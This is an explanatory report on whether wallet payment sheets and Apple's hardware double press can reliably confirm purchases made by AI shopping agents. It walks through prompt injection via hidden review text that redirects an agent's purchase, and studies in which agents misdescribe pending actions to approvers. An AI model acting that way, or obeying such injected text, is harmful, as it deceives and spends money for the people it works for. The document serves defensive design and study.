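# Wallet payment sheets and secure hardware buttons as confirmation for purchases by AI agents

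## What is a wallet payment sheet, and why ask it to confirm an AI agent's purchase?

A payment sheet is the panel that appears when someone pays with Apple Pay or Google Pay in an app or on a website. It shows the card, the amount and the payee, and the buyer must approve the payment with a face, a fingerprint or a passcode before it can proceed. The phone's operating system or the wallet's own software draws the panel, not the shop. On many Apple devices the buyer must also double-press a physical button connected directly to security hardware, so that other software cannot fake the press. Apple and Google designed these steps for people who do their own shopping. AI agents now do some of the shopping, which raises the question of whether a person can use the same panel and button to approve a purchase that an agent put together.

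Suppose a person asks an AI agent to buy wireless headphones for under $80. The agent picks a $72 pair, puts it in a cart and reaches a checkout, where delivery brings the total to $78 and somebody still has to approve the purchase. This is an agent checkout, meaning a purchase in which an AI agent chose the goods, filled the cart or started the payment.

On 28 September 2026, the e-commerce platform Shopify opened its checkout to AI agents that work inside a shopper's browser. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that such an agent can read the checkout, change the address or delivery option, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Before that, it could only search the store and fill a cart. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the buyer must confirm before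 the order is placed. Other retailers are still deciding whether and how to let agents in, according to *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

So it matters what counts as the shopper agreeing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents, starts from this problem. According to its overview, today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, similarly complains that the existing infrastructure is designed for a human at the checkout and offers little verifiable evidence of what that human intended.

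### Why a "yes" in the chat is weak evidence

The simplest way to confirm a purchase is by message in the agent's own chat. For example, the agent reports that it has found wireless headphones for $78 including delivery, and the person types "yes".

This confirmation is unreliable because the agent wrote the question. If the agent misread the page and the cart holds a refurbished pair, the summary repeats the mistake, and the person agrees to buy different headphones from the ones in the cart. If text on the page misled the agent, the summary may be wrong in whatever way the writer of that text wanted. An agent that operates the browser may also be able to press the order button regardless of what the person typed.

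Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a test for approvals of this kind. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows. A typed "yes" meets neither condition. To measure how much it matters who writes the description, they also replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from a standard test suite, with an agent that misdescribed what it was about to do. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when trusted code wrote the description from the pending action. The approver was a program, not a person, and it compared the description with the task more reliably than any person would, so 3% is a best case. The gap between the two figures is still informative, because even a perfectly careful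 reader would find nothing wrong with a well-made false summary.

However, when the simulated approver relied on the agent's explanation, which still appeared beside the trusted description, the attack again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation from the screen reduced that to 5%. An ordinary payment sheet has an advantage here because it has no space for an agent's explanation, but the person buying headphones will probably have read one in the chat a few seconds earlier.

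*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in confirmations for agents that operate a browser. The model usually writes the description of the pending action or copies it from labels on the page, and an attacker can influence both. The proposed defence builds the confirmation from the form that the browser is about to submit and shows it in the browser's own frame, where the page cannot alter it. In 24 test scenarios, again with a simulated approver, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without this defence, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents finished 78% of the legitimate tasks. The paper traces the idea to an old principle in digital signing, "What You See Is What You Sign".

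AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "Trusted Surface" to obtain consent and forbids a language model from running that surface, because "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". Other designs are looser. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for example, the merchant returns the authoritative cart and amount, but the agent displays them to the buyer, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026).

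Before each purchase with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint rather than a typed "yes", according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). This check is good evidence of who approved the purchase. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the agent never sees the real card details. But the approval screen comes from the same company as the agent, and it helps catch an agent's misreading of the page only if its contents are reliable. They would be if ordinary code copied them from the merchant's order, but a model writing its own summary could repeat the misreading, just as it could in a chat.

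### The sheet, the parties and the chips

The main reason to consider a wallet's payment sheet is that it comes from neither the agent nor the shop. AP2's specification allows for something like it. Under AP2's specification, when the person approves the final checkout directly, a traditional online purchase can often replace the protocol's own procedure, with the merchant and the Trusted Surface communicating directly. A payment sheet already works in roughly this way, because the merchant passes the amount to the wallet and the wallet shows it, without the agent having to describe anything.

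Six parties take part in the headphones purchase. The person wants the headphones and pays for them. The agent finds them and brings the order to the checkout. The merchant sells them and sets the price. The wallet provider, here Apple or Google, supplies the wallet, the software that manages the person's cards and shows the payment sheet. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment request to the issuer, the bank that gave the person the card. The issuer accepts or declines the charge.

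An Apple device uses three pieces of hardware to handle a payment. The application processor is the main chip, which runs the operating system and apps and draws everything on the screen, including the payment sheet. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor that checks the face, fingerprint or passcode and authorises the payment. The Secure Element is a certified payment chip that stores the card credentials as a Device Account Number, which replaces the number on the card. It also produces the payment cryptogram, a one-time code that lets the card network or the issuer verify that payment. For purchases in apps and on the web, Apple's servers also re-encrypt the payment credentials before passing them on.

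An agent that runs as an app or in a browser runs on the application processor, so this division prevents it from reading the card credentials in the Secure Element or passing a face check on its own. The division gives less protection to what appears on the screen, because the application processor draws that too. Apple's current design for the sheet lets buyers swipe between cards and see balances and rewards, which helps them choose how to pay but adds no information about what they are buying.

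### Four things a confirmation might prove

People speak of "confirming" a purchase as if it were one thing. An approval might prove any of the following, and it can prove one without the others:

1. The right person was present.
2. The person acted deliberately.
3. The person saw correct details.
4. The purchase matched the request.

Authentication, the check of a face, fingerprint or passcode, helps establish who is approving a purchase, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that they want to buy. The Apple blog Daring Fireball explained in *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) that someone who can see a purchase prompt is already looking at the phone, so a face scan alone would succeed whether or not they wanted to buy. A button on the screen could confirm their decision, but it would be only as secure as the operating system. Apple instead uses what it calls secure intent, a physical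 action, such as the double press, that reaches the Secure Enclave without passing through the operating system.

The third question is whether the sheet showed $78 and the right shop, and whether that shop then took $78. European payment law addresses this through dynamic linking, which requires an authentication code to be specific to one amount and one payee. A sheet can meet that requirement without settling the fourth question, because the wallet never received the person's request for wireless headphones under $80 and so can't compare the order with it.

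Stronger signatures do not close this gap. In AP2, the user signs mandates, which record what an agent is allowed to buy. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can manipulate the agent before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, similarly found that the agent chooses the product in earlier reasoning steps, which the cryptography does not protect.

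That leaves the person, who knows what they asked for and can compare it with what the screen shows, if it shows enough. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when the approver saw the full action. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, and the hidden details were things such as an extra email recipient, so the figures do not transfer to shopping. The same problem applies, though, because a buyer who sees only "$78" and a shop's name can't tell whether the agent chose new headphones or refurbished ones.

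### What can go wrong

In the mildest threat, nobody is dishonest, but the agent picks a wired pair by mistake and the person approves an accurate sheet for the wrong goods. The first three proofs can hold while the fourth fails. This may well be the most common case, and secure hardware helps least with it.

A manipulated agent can also make the wrong purchase, but for someone else's benefit. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) includes a test case in which a user asks a shopping agent for a particular smart watch, and text in a product review, disguised as a message from the user, tells the agent to buy a different item first. A payment sheet would at least show the person that extra purchase, provided the agent cannot approve it alone. The sheet would not show what prompted the purchase, and the agent might sincerely give a reason for it in the chat.

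A dishonest merchant can also inflate a purchase without touching the agent's instructions. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how manipulative web design affects agents, describes hidden fees that appear at checkout, items that the site adds to the cart unasked, and extras that the buyer has to deselect. If the headphones cost $66 and the shop added a $12 protection plan, the sheet would correctly show $78, which is under the limit. The merchant also supplies the amount that the wallet displays, so the sheet's accuracy depends partly on a party with a reason to misstate it.

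A malicious app can trick a person into confirming a purchase they don't intend to make. Daring Fireball describes scam apps on older iPhones that showed a purchase prompt without warning. The home button on those phones was also the fingerprint reader, so a person who touched it to leave the app risked approving the charge. The phone would correctly identify the person, even though they had decided against the purchase. An agent that often opens payment sheets could make a fraudulent prompt harder to notice, since the person would be expecting one at about that time.

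The last threat is a compromised operating system, where an attacker controls the software that runs everything else on the application processor. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* states that even this software cannot fake a press of the button. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine did almost exactly as well as one on a separate phone, but none of those experiments compromised the machine's display. Special hardware is useful mainly when the display is compromised, but on a phone it protects the button press better than it protects what the screen shows. A compromised system could in principle show $78 for headphones while a different payment awaits the button press. Hardware wallets, the small devices that sign cryptocurrency transactions, address this with a trusted display, a screen that stays correct even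 when an attacker has taken over the computer the wallet is plugged into.

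## How does Apple's double press prove that a person approved?

Suppose the agent has brought the $78 headphones order to a checkout that accepts Apple Pay, and the payment sheet is showing on the person's iPhone. When the person double-presses the side button and looks at the phone, the phone's security hardware exchanges a few messages and the payment goes through. The bank relies on the result of that exchange as evidence that its customer approved. The strength of that evidence depends on what the messages contain and who could have forged them.

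### From the sheet to the bank

A detailed public description comes from Apple (2024), in its security target for the iPhone 15 Pro. A security target is a document in which a manufacturer sets out, for independent evaluators, what a product must do and which attacks it must withstand. For a purchase in an app or on a website, the steps are roughly these:

1. The shop's app or web page asks for an Apple Pay payment, and iOS shows the payment sheet.
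2. The person double-presses the side button, and the signal goes straight to the Secure Enclave.
3. The person looks at the phone or enters the passcode, and the Secure Enclave checks the face or the code.
4. The Secure Enclave sends the Secure Element a signed authorisation.
5. The phone fetches a one-time number from Apple's servers and passes it, with the details of the transaction, to the Secure Element, which computes the payment cryptogram.
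6. Apple's servers check that the number is the one they issued, then re-encrypt the payment so that only this merchant can read it.
7. The merchant submits the payment, and the issuer or its card network verifies the cryptogram before accepting the charge.

The approval consists of the press and the face check. Apple calls the press "user intent" and the face check "user authentication", and the Secure Enclave has to establish both before the phone can pay.

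The security target turns this into an access rule. Authorised payment data may go to the Secure Element only if the user has double-clicked the side button and the phone has authenticated the user again for this transaction. The new authentication must come within 60 seconds of the request to validate the payment. An unlocked phone is therefore not enough, even if its owner unlocked it with their face a moment ago. Apple left a place in the rule for further conditions that would allow a payment, and filled it with "none". A phone with its passcode turned off cannot pay at all. (Transit cards in express mode, which pay at ticket gates without a face check or passcode, are outside the scope of the document.)

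The attack on Apple's list that is most relevant to agents is the "silent transaction", in which someone changes how the phone behaves so that it pays without the owner's knowledge. An agent that bought things without asking would look much the same to the owner. The access rule is a good defence against this because a purchase can't go through while nobody is touching the phone.

The double press also expires. A person paying in an app or on the web has to press again if the payment isn't complete within 60 seconds, according to the January edition of Apple's platform security guide (Apple, 2026). In shops, according to the same guide, someone who switches to a different card after the face check must pass another face check but doesn't need to press again. So the press confirms in general that the person wants to pay. It stays valid for a short time and isn't tied to a particular card.

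### How the Secure Element knows the authorisation is real

The Secure Enclave and the Secure Element have no direct connection. The Secure Element connects to the contactless payment controller, which connects to the application processor, the chip an attacker is most likely to control. Apple therefore used cryptography to protect communication between the Secure Enclave and the Secure Element.

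Apple explains in its support document on payment authorisation that the Secure Enclave and the Secure Element share a secret, the pairing key, which is set up in the factory. The Secure Enclave generates this key from its own secret, unique to the device, and the Secure Element's identifier. It then transfers the key to a hardware security module, a machine that guards cryptographic keys, which injects it into the Secure Element. The Secure Enclave and the Secure Element then use the key to encrypt and authenticate everything they send each other. Malicious software on the application processor might be able to block an authorisation, but without the key it cannot create one that the Secure Element would accept.

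Each authorisation also depends on a second secret, the Authorization Random value, or AR. The Secure Enclave generates it when the user first adds a card and keeps the same value across payments for as long as Apple Pay stays on. The Secure Element lets a card pay only if the authorisation comes with the same pairing key and AR value as when the user added the card.

This lets the phone quickly disable every card at once. If the user turns off the passcode, signs out of iCloud or erases the phone, the operating system makes the Secure Enclave mark its AR value as invalid. The Secure Enclave can then no longer authorise payments with the old cards, even if the phone is offline and Apple's servers have not yet been notified. If the Secure Element later receives a new AR value, it marks all the earlier cards as terminated. The Secure Enclave also protects the value against rollback, so an attacker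 should not be able to restore a copy from before the cards were disabled.

Neither secret would be much use if an attacker could record a genuine approval and play it back. Apple guards against this in three places:

- On the link between the Secure Enclave and the Secure Element, both sides use one-time values, so a recorded authorisation doesn't work twice.
- In the cryptogram, the Secure Element includes a counter that goes up with every transaction. It computes the code with a key that the card network, the issuer or both also hold, which lets them check it.
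- For online payments, Apple's servers supply the one-time number in step 5 and reject a payment that comes back with the wrong one. In a shop, the payment terminal supplies a similar number.

An agent that obtained one approval for headphones could not replay it to buy a second pair. A merchant token is different because a shop can charge it again by arrangement, without replaying an approval.

### Why software cannot fake the press

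An on-screen button is only as secure as the operating system, which sends the app a message when someone presses the button. Malware that controls the operating system can send the same message when nobody has touched anything, and the app cannot distinguish the two.

The side button on an iPhone has a second connection, the physical link used for secure intent. Apple designed this link to resist even software that has root privileges or runs in the kernel. Root is the account with full administrative rights, and the kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls everything else that runs on the main chip. Software at that level can read the screen, fake taps and imitate any app, but it can't produce an electrical signal on a wire it doesn't control.

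That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but outsiders have little to check it against because Apple's public account of the link is only a few sentences long. The same guide includes a circuit diagram for the switch that disconnects a MacBook's microphone when the lid closes, but nothing comparable for the button.

The claim also holds only if the Secure Enclave is intact. The Secure Enclave runs its own small operating system and checks Apple's signature on that system before starting it. It encrypts its working memory, and if it detects that something has altered the memory, it refuses all requests until the device restarts. An attacker who got past these protections could authorise payments without any press, but that would be far harder than taking over an app and probably much harder than taking over the kernel.

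A more practical limit is that a press counts when the user interface has prompted for it, so a compromised phone, which can't press its own button, can still prompt the owner to press it.

### Different devices, different gestures

Apple uses the term secure intent across its products, but the gesture and the identity check vary.

| Device | Physical act that counts as intent | Check of who is present |
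|---|---|---|
| iPhone or iPad with Face ID | Double press of the side button | Face or passcode, for each payment |
| iPhone or iPad with Touch ID | The fingerprint scan | The same scan |
| Mac with Apple silicon and Touch ID | The fingerprint scan, or a double press of the Touch ID button | The same scan, or the account password |
| Apple Watch | Double press of the side button | Passcode, entered to unlock the watch |
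| Vision Pro | Double press of the top button | Iris scan or passcode, for each payment |

On Touch ID devices, Apple treats touching the sensor, combined with a successful match, as confirmation of intent, so the same gesture both authenticates the person and approves the payment. But people also touch a fingerprint sensor for other reasons, which scam apps on older iPhones exploited, whereas hardly anyone double-presses a side button by accident while looking at a payment sheet. In an agent checkout, the sheet may appear at a moment the person didn't choose, so the separate press is better evidence that they meant to pay.

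A Mac's fingerprint sensor can be in a separate wireless keyboard. The keyboard only reads the fingerprint, and the Secure Enclave in the Mac matches it. Because no internal wire connects the two, Apple requires a secure pairing in which the keyboard and the Mac prove their identities with keys held in hardware. They then encrypt the fingerprint data that passes between them. The person setting up the pairing must physically confirm it by pressing the Mac's power button twice or matching a finger already enrolled on the Mac. Someone who prefers not to use a fingerprint can enter the Mac's password and press the keyboard's Touch ID button twice.

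The Apple Watch provides the weakest evidence of who pressed the button. Apple requires only that the user has unlocked the watch with a passcode and double-presses the side button. It doesn't require a new check for each payment, so the user may have entered the passcode hours before someone presses the button. The watch can also unlock a paired iPhone when the owner is wearing a mask, but that unlock doesn't count as authentication for Apple Pay on the phone.

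Apple's Vision Pro headset works much like the iPhone, with a press followed by an iris scan. Apple (2025) writes in its security target for the headset that the iris system also tracks the wearer's gaze to confirm attention. The headset has a contactless controller but no antenna for it, so wearers can pay with it only in apps and on the web, where agent checkouts happen anyway.

### What a passcode changes

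A person can enter the passcode instead of using the face check at any time. The phone offers this option automatically after two failed face matches, or three failed fingerprint matches, and requires the passcode after five failures. The access rule accepts either a correct passcode or a matching face, and gives them equal weight.

Face ID, Touch ID and a passcode are evidence of different things, though. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face would unlock someone's iPhone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, or as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner has set up a second appearance. A false face match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. For fingerprints, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and as much as 1 in 10,000 with five. A passcode shows only that whoever approved the payment knew it, and many people have told theirs to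 a partner or child.

Apple's signed authorisation includes the type of authentication, and some card schemes use the result of the user check when they compute the cryptogram. Apple's optional Stolen Device Protection setting removes the passcode fallback for some sensitive actions, such as sending money to another person with Apple Cash, but not for ordinary Apple Pay purchases.

Someone who pays by passcode on a Face ID iPhone still has to double-press the button, so software that had learned the passcode would still lack the physical press needed for approval.

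### When a person cannot press the button

Some people cannot double-press a button, or cannot do it fast enough. Apple offers two slower click speeds, which still require the physical press. But according to Apple's *Adjust settings for the side or Home button on iPhone*, people with a Face ID iPhone can also confirm payments with AssistiveTouch or Switch Control instead of the double press. AssistiveTouch is an on-screen menu that stands in for gestures and buttons, and Switch Control lets someone operate the phone through external switches.

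Turning on the AssistiveTouch option requires someone to press the physical side button. Tobii Dynavox's *How do I Double Click to Install or pay*, written for people who control an iPad or iPhone with their eyes, describes the steps. The user or a helper switches on "Confirm with AssistiveTouch", double-presses the side button, enters the passcode if prompted, and double-presses again. After that, the user no longer needs the side button to confirm. Kobiton's *Set up a device for Apple Pay* gives the same one-time procedure to people who test apps on remotely hosted phones.

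In a January 2026 reply to panthereal (2025), *Use action button for Double-click to pay with Apple Pay*, a user on Apple's support forum reports paying with AssistiveTouch on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The on-screen Apple Pay button appears only during an active transaction, and the phone still requires Face ID.

AssistiveTouch weakens the evidence of intent. With the standard setting, each payment has its own button press, carried on a wire that software can't reach. With AssistiveTouch, the owner presses the button at the start, which in effect authorizes later confirmations by taps on a screen that the operating system manages. Apple does not explain how such a tap reaches the Secure Enclave. Its claim about kernel-level software is about the physical button, so it would be unwise to assume that the claim still holds for a phone in this mode.

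This is a reasonable trade-off for people who otherwise couldn't use Apple Pay on their own, and few attackers could switch the option on, because that requires physical access to the device. But according to Apple's public descriptions, the payment doesn't include anything that shows the merchant which kind of confirmation the buyer used, so an Apple Pay approval alone doesn't prove a physical press.

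### What the certificates cover

Evidence also comes from accredited laboratories, which evaluate Apple's devices under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations. Government bodies certify the results. Apple pays for the evaluations because European payment law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, and banks need to know that Apple Pay supports it.

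The newest certificate on Apple's list for the iPhone Pro line is *Strong Customer Authentication for Apple Pay on iPhone 16 Pro* (ANSSI, 2025). ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, issued it on 23 October 2025 for one model running one exact build of iOS 18.4, and it is valid for five years. Certificates for an Apple Watch and a Mac mini carry the same date. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2025) certified the third-generation iPhone SE, also on iOS 18.4, in December. ANSSI (2026) then certified the Vision Pro, in a certificate that the database sec-certs dates to 5 February 2026.

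These evaluations lag behind Apple's products. Apple's January 2026 guide describes iOS 26.1, but the newest iPhone software on Apple's list of certificates is iOS 18.4, from the previous major version (the numbering skipped from 18 to 26). An up-to-date iPhone is likely to be running software that no evaluator has examined for this purpose. The older results are still some evidence about newer iPhones, because the design of the button and the Secure Enclave probably changes much less from year to year than the rest of the system.

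All of these certificates are at level EAL2+. The scale runs from EAL1 to EAL7 and measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how secure the product is. At EAL2, the evaluators:

- read a specification of the security functions, a basic description of the design and the instructions for users
- check how the manufacturer tracks versions and delivers the product
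- review the manufacturer's tests, repeat a sample of them and run some of their own
- look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, with the skill and resources of a basic attacker, the lowest grade that the standard defines

The plus sign stands for two additions, a fuller specification of the interfaces and a systematic procedure for fixing flaws after release. The package doesn't include a source code review, which the standard's levels don't require until EAL4. Apple justifies its choice of EAL2 only by writing that the level is "appropriate for the model of attack of Apple Pay."

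So the certificates are decent evidence that the access rule works as described in normal use, and that someone without special skills can't easily get around it. They are much weaker evidence for the claim about the kernel, because taking over an iPhone's kernel requires far more than basic skill. The security target for the iPhone 15 Pro also excludes the kernel from the evaluation, along with the Secure Element, which has a separate certificate. The target's list of evaluated components includes the Face ID sensor and the touchscreen but doesn't mention the side button by name, even though the access rule depends on it. A bank that wants assurance about a fully compromised phone has to rely mainly on Apple's engineering and reputation.

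The evaluation also makes assumptions about the user, including that they have authorised all the Apple Pay activity on the device. In its guidance for the certified iPhone 16 Pro, Apple (2025) makes this the user's responsibility, along with keeping the passcode safe and enrolling nobody else's face. This is reasonable when people do their own shopping, because someone who has just filled a cart can be expected to know what they are paying for. In an agent checkout, however, the confirmation is supposed to establish whether the user authorised the purchase, which the evaluation already assumes.

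### What the press carries

For the evaluators, Apple defines user intent as a "state of the device resulting from a physical interaction of the User". This definition is modest but accurate, since the button sends a signal, the Secure Enclave registers it, and the phone enters a state in which it may pay. The authorisation then sent to the Secure Element specifies the type of authentication the person used and whether the payment is contactless or online. Apple does not describe it as including who filled the cart or what the person had read beforehand.

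Pressing twice puts the phone into this state whether the buyer has compared the order with the shop's page and wants those exact headphones or has only glanced at the total.

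## How firmly is what the Apple Pay sheet shows tied to what is paid?

Suppose the sheet shows a card, $78 and the name of the shop, and the buyer reads all of it before pressing the button. Apple makes it hard for anyone to change the payment after that. But the sheet may already have been wrong, because the merchant supplies most of its contents and ordinary software on the application processor draws them.

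### Who fills in the sheet

To open the sheet, the shop's app or web page gives iOS a payment request, a structured description of the payment. According to Apple, a system object presents the sheet and prompts the user to authorise the request. The merchant chooses most of the words and numbers on the sheet, but iOS draws it from the request.

| Part of the sheet | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
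| Card | The buyer's choice in the wallet |
| Amount | The last item in the merchant's list of costs |
| Payee's name | The label that the merchant gives to that last item |
| Delivery, tax, discounts and other line items | The rest of the merchant's list |
| Delivery address and contact details | The buyer, in whichever fields the merchant asks for |

For the headphones, the list from a shop called Northside Audio might read "Subtotal, $72", "Delivery, $6" and "Northside Audio, $78". Apple's *paymentSummaryItems*, the developer page for this list, says Apple Pay uses the last item as the grand total. So iOS takes the $78 from the merchant instead of calculating it. Apple's *PKPaymentSummaryItem* mentions taxes, discounts and shipping as other typical items. Apple describes a similar request for websites, with one field for the total and another for line items.

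An app's request also includes a merchant identifier, which matters for the cryptography. According to Apple, the request can include a four-digit code for the type of goods or services the merchant provides. That code describes the merchant, so it would be the same for new headphones and refurbished ones.

The payee's name on the sheet is only a label that the developer supplies. In a 2024 version of its design guidance, Apple tells developers to put a business name after the word "Pay", and to use the same name that people will see when they look for the charge later. In *Merchant's name on the payment sheet is missing*, Arif (2023) asked other programmers how to fix a sheet that Apple had objected to. The app had labelled the last item "Total", so that word appeared where the shop's name should have been. iOS had evidently displayed the text it received, and Apple noticed the mistake only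 by looking at the sheet. A dishonest developer could presumably show Apple a proper name and switch to another one afterwards.

In the same guidance, Apple tells developers not to use line items to list the products in the purchase. People who have just filled a cart themselves don't need such a list. But when an agent does the shopping, the sheet may be the only account of the purchase the buyer reads that doesn't come from the agent, and if the shop follows Apple's advice, the sheet won't list the products. The line items that do appear can also mislead, since the merchant writes them.

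The total can also change while the sheet is open. Apple's security target for the third-generation iPhone SE (Apple, 2025) states that the app receives only the city, state and postal code before the approval, so that it can calculate the final shipping cost. If the agent quoted $78 before the shop had the destination, the sheet may show a different total, and the buyer approves the total on the sheet. Since iOS 16, one sheet can also contain amounts for several merchants, such as the airline, hotel and car rental company in a travel package, and a single press pays all of them.

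### Who can collect the payment

A shop can't collect an Apple Pay payment just by putting a name on the sheet. An app needs an entitlement, a permission that lists the merchant identifiers it may use. A website must register with Apple, whose servers check that the site controls its web address and then issue it a certificate. The site uses this certificate to get a new merchant session from Apple for every transaction, and Apple signs the session data.

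This gives Apple a good idea of which registered business opened the sheet. It doesn't show that the business is honest or that it is the one the buyer had in mind. A fraudulent shop can control its own web address too. Some shops accept Apple Pay through an e-commerce platform, for which Apple (2025) publishes a separate integration guide. In those cases, the name on the sheet may not belong to the company that set up the payment.

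With iOS 18 or later, a buyer can check out in a non-Apple browser on a computer and see the payment sheet on an iPhone. The buyer scans a code with the phone's camera, and Apple's servers relay messages between the site and the phone. After that, the process is the same as for any other web payment.

After the buyer approves, Apple's servers re-encrypt the payment with the merchant identifier's key and sign it, so someone who intercepted the headphones payment couldn't spend it at another shop.

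The merchant then has some checking to do. Apple lists these steps:

1. Send the payment data to the merchant's own server, along with the order information.
2. Verify the signature and hashes on the payment data.
3. Decrypt the data and confirm the transaction identifier, the currency, the amount and any extra data that the merchant attached.
4. Submit the payment to the card network and the order to the merchant's order system.

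If any check fails, the merchant should ignore the transaction, according to Apple's *Payment token format reference*.

The check on the amount matters because the payment request starts on the buyer's device, where a faulty page or an agent might have altered it. Suppose the total is changed from $78 to $1 before the sheet opens. The buyer approves $1, and the phone produces a cryptographically valid payment for $1. The shop's server finds the problem when it compares the payment with its own record of the order. The currency needs the same check, because 78 could be dollars or pounds. Waffo, a payments company, gives an example of decrypted Apple Pay data that has separate fields for amount and currency.

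Merchants can use the transaction identifier to avoid processing a payment twice. *Decrypt Apple Pay tokens*, which the payment processor Adyen wrote for its merchants, tells them to check that they haven't already processed a payment with the same identifier and to verify the original details of the request. If a merchant lets Adyen decrypt the data instead, the two companies need to be clear about who compares the payment with the order.

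### What dynamic linking requires

These checks mostly protect the merchant. A merchant that wanted to charge $98 after the buyer approved $78 would have no reason to perform them honestly, so someone else has to protect the buyer.

European law requires such protection. Apple wrote its security target to show that Apple Pay meets the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015/2366) and the regulation on strong customer authentication that supplements it (2018/389). In the target, Apple commits itself to four conditions for dynamic linking:

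- (a) The payer knows the amount of the payment and the payee.
- (b) The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when starting the transaction.
- (c) The code that the payment service provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- (d) Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Condition (a) is about the screen, and the others are about what happens to the code. Apple assigns (a) and (b) mainly to the phone, which has to show the details, authenticate the buyer and protect the payment data. For (c) and (d), Apple relies on its own servers and the card issuer. The target classes their work as objectives for the environment, so a certificate for the phone assumes that work and doesn't test it.

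According to Apple's guidance for the iPhone 16 Pro, the model that ANSSI certified, Apple's server preserves the link between the approval and the payment details, and the issuer or its service provider verifies that link. If the verification fails, the payment is invalid. So the issuer should be the one to stop the shop from charging $98.

How the issuer does this is less clear. The amount and the payee aren't among the inputs Apple lists for the payment cryptogram, but the list is open-ended and practice may differ between card schemes. Apple says in its public documents that the link is cryptographic and that the issuer checks it, but not which values the issuer compares, so readers can't verify this step from those documents.

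Apple describes the check more concretely for Apple Cash, its service for sending money to other people. Apple's server receives a quote before the user approves the transfer and later compares it with the transaction data the phone produced. If the amount or recipient has changed, the transfer can't go ahead. Neither the guidance nor the target describes a comparison like this for ordinary purchases. Such a comparison would help against tampering after the quote, but not if the phone sent the server one amount and showed the buyer another.

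The last check is the card statement, which Apple counts as "an additional verification point" against corrupted payments. Issuers must ensure that it shows the amount and recipient of each transaction. Buyers can use it to spot a wrong charge only after the payment has gone through.

None of the four conditions concerns the goods, so a payment for refurbished headphones satisfies all of them if the price and the shop are the same. Apple's definition of payment data allows Apple and the card issuer to add "critical elements" beyond the amount, the payer and the recipient, but the documents give no example of them adding the contents of the cart.

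### Tying the payment to the order

Merchants can tie the contents of the cart to the payment by using applicationData, an optional field in payment requests from apps and websites. It can hold something like an order number or a customer's identity. The Secure Element receives this data for signing, and the encrypted payment data then contains a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes even slightly. The merchant is responsible for checking that the hash matches.

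Apple suggests this as a way to stop somebody from diverting a transaction to a different customer. A shop could use the same field to bind a whole order:

1. Before the sheet opens, the shop's server fixes the details of the order, including the model, the condition, the quantity, the price and the delivery address.
2. The server writes these details in a standard format and puts the record, or a hash of it, in applicationData.
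3. The buyer approves the payment, which comes back to the shop with the hash inside.
4. The server computes the hash again from the order it is about to ship, and refuses to continue if the two differ.

Step 4 would fail if the agent replaced the new pair with a refurbished one while the sheet was open, or if a bug in the shop's software matched the payment to another customer's cart. This check takes little effort and protects against changes to the order between when the sheet opens and when the parcel ships, so a shop that lets agents edit its checkout has a good reason to use it.

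The hash proves much less to the buyer. If the agent had put the refurbished headphones in the cart before step 1, the hash would cover them and still match. Apple doesn't describe the sheet as displaying the data, and nobody could recognise the headphones from a hash anyway. The shop both writes the record and checks it, so the check doesn't protect the buyer from a dishonest shop.

The buyer doesn't get useful evidence either, because the hash arrives in data encrypted for the merchant. Apple couldn't settle a dispute about the goods, because it keeps only anonymous information, such as an approximate amount, and never what the user is buying. A shop could help by sending the buyer the full order record before opening the sheet. The buyer could then compare it with the original request, and later with the goods delivered.

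### The button is better protected than the picture

Unlike the button, the sheet has no direct connection to the Secure Enclave. The $78 in the merchant's request passes through the wallet software, the iOS user interface software, and the screen drivers before the buyer sees it. All of these run on the application processor, under the kernel's control.

Apple's security target requires this software to display the card, the amount and the payee before the buyer confirms the payment. The software must then send the Secure Element the same details it displayed, and nobody should be able to corrupt them on the way. The security target for the iPhone 15 Pro, which sec-certs hosts, contains the same rule for a phone that uses a double press.

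This is very close to the guarantee that a confirmation step needs. But the evaluation covered the wallet and the interface software, not the kernel, which controls the memory of the programs that run on top of it. It also left out the graphics processor, which Apple describes as irrelevant to the security functions. An attacker who had taken over the kernel might make the screen show $78 while the wallet software processed a payment of $98, and the wallet software would not detect that its rule had been broken.

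Apple says it designed the Secure Enclave to keep sensitive user data secure even if the kernel is compromised, which should protect the fingerprint data and the keys. It makes no similar claim in either target about what the screen shows.

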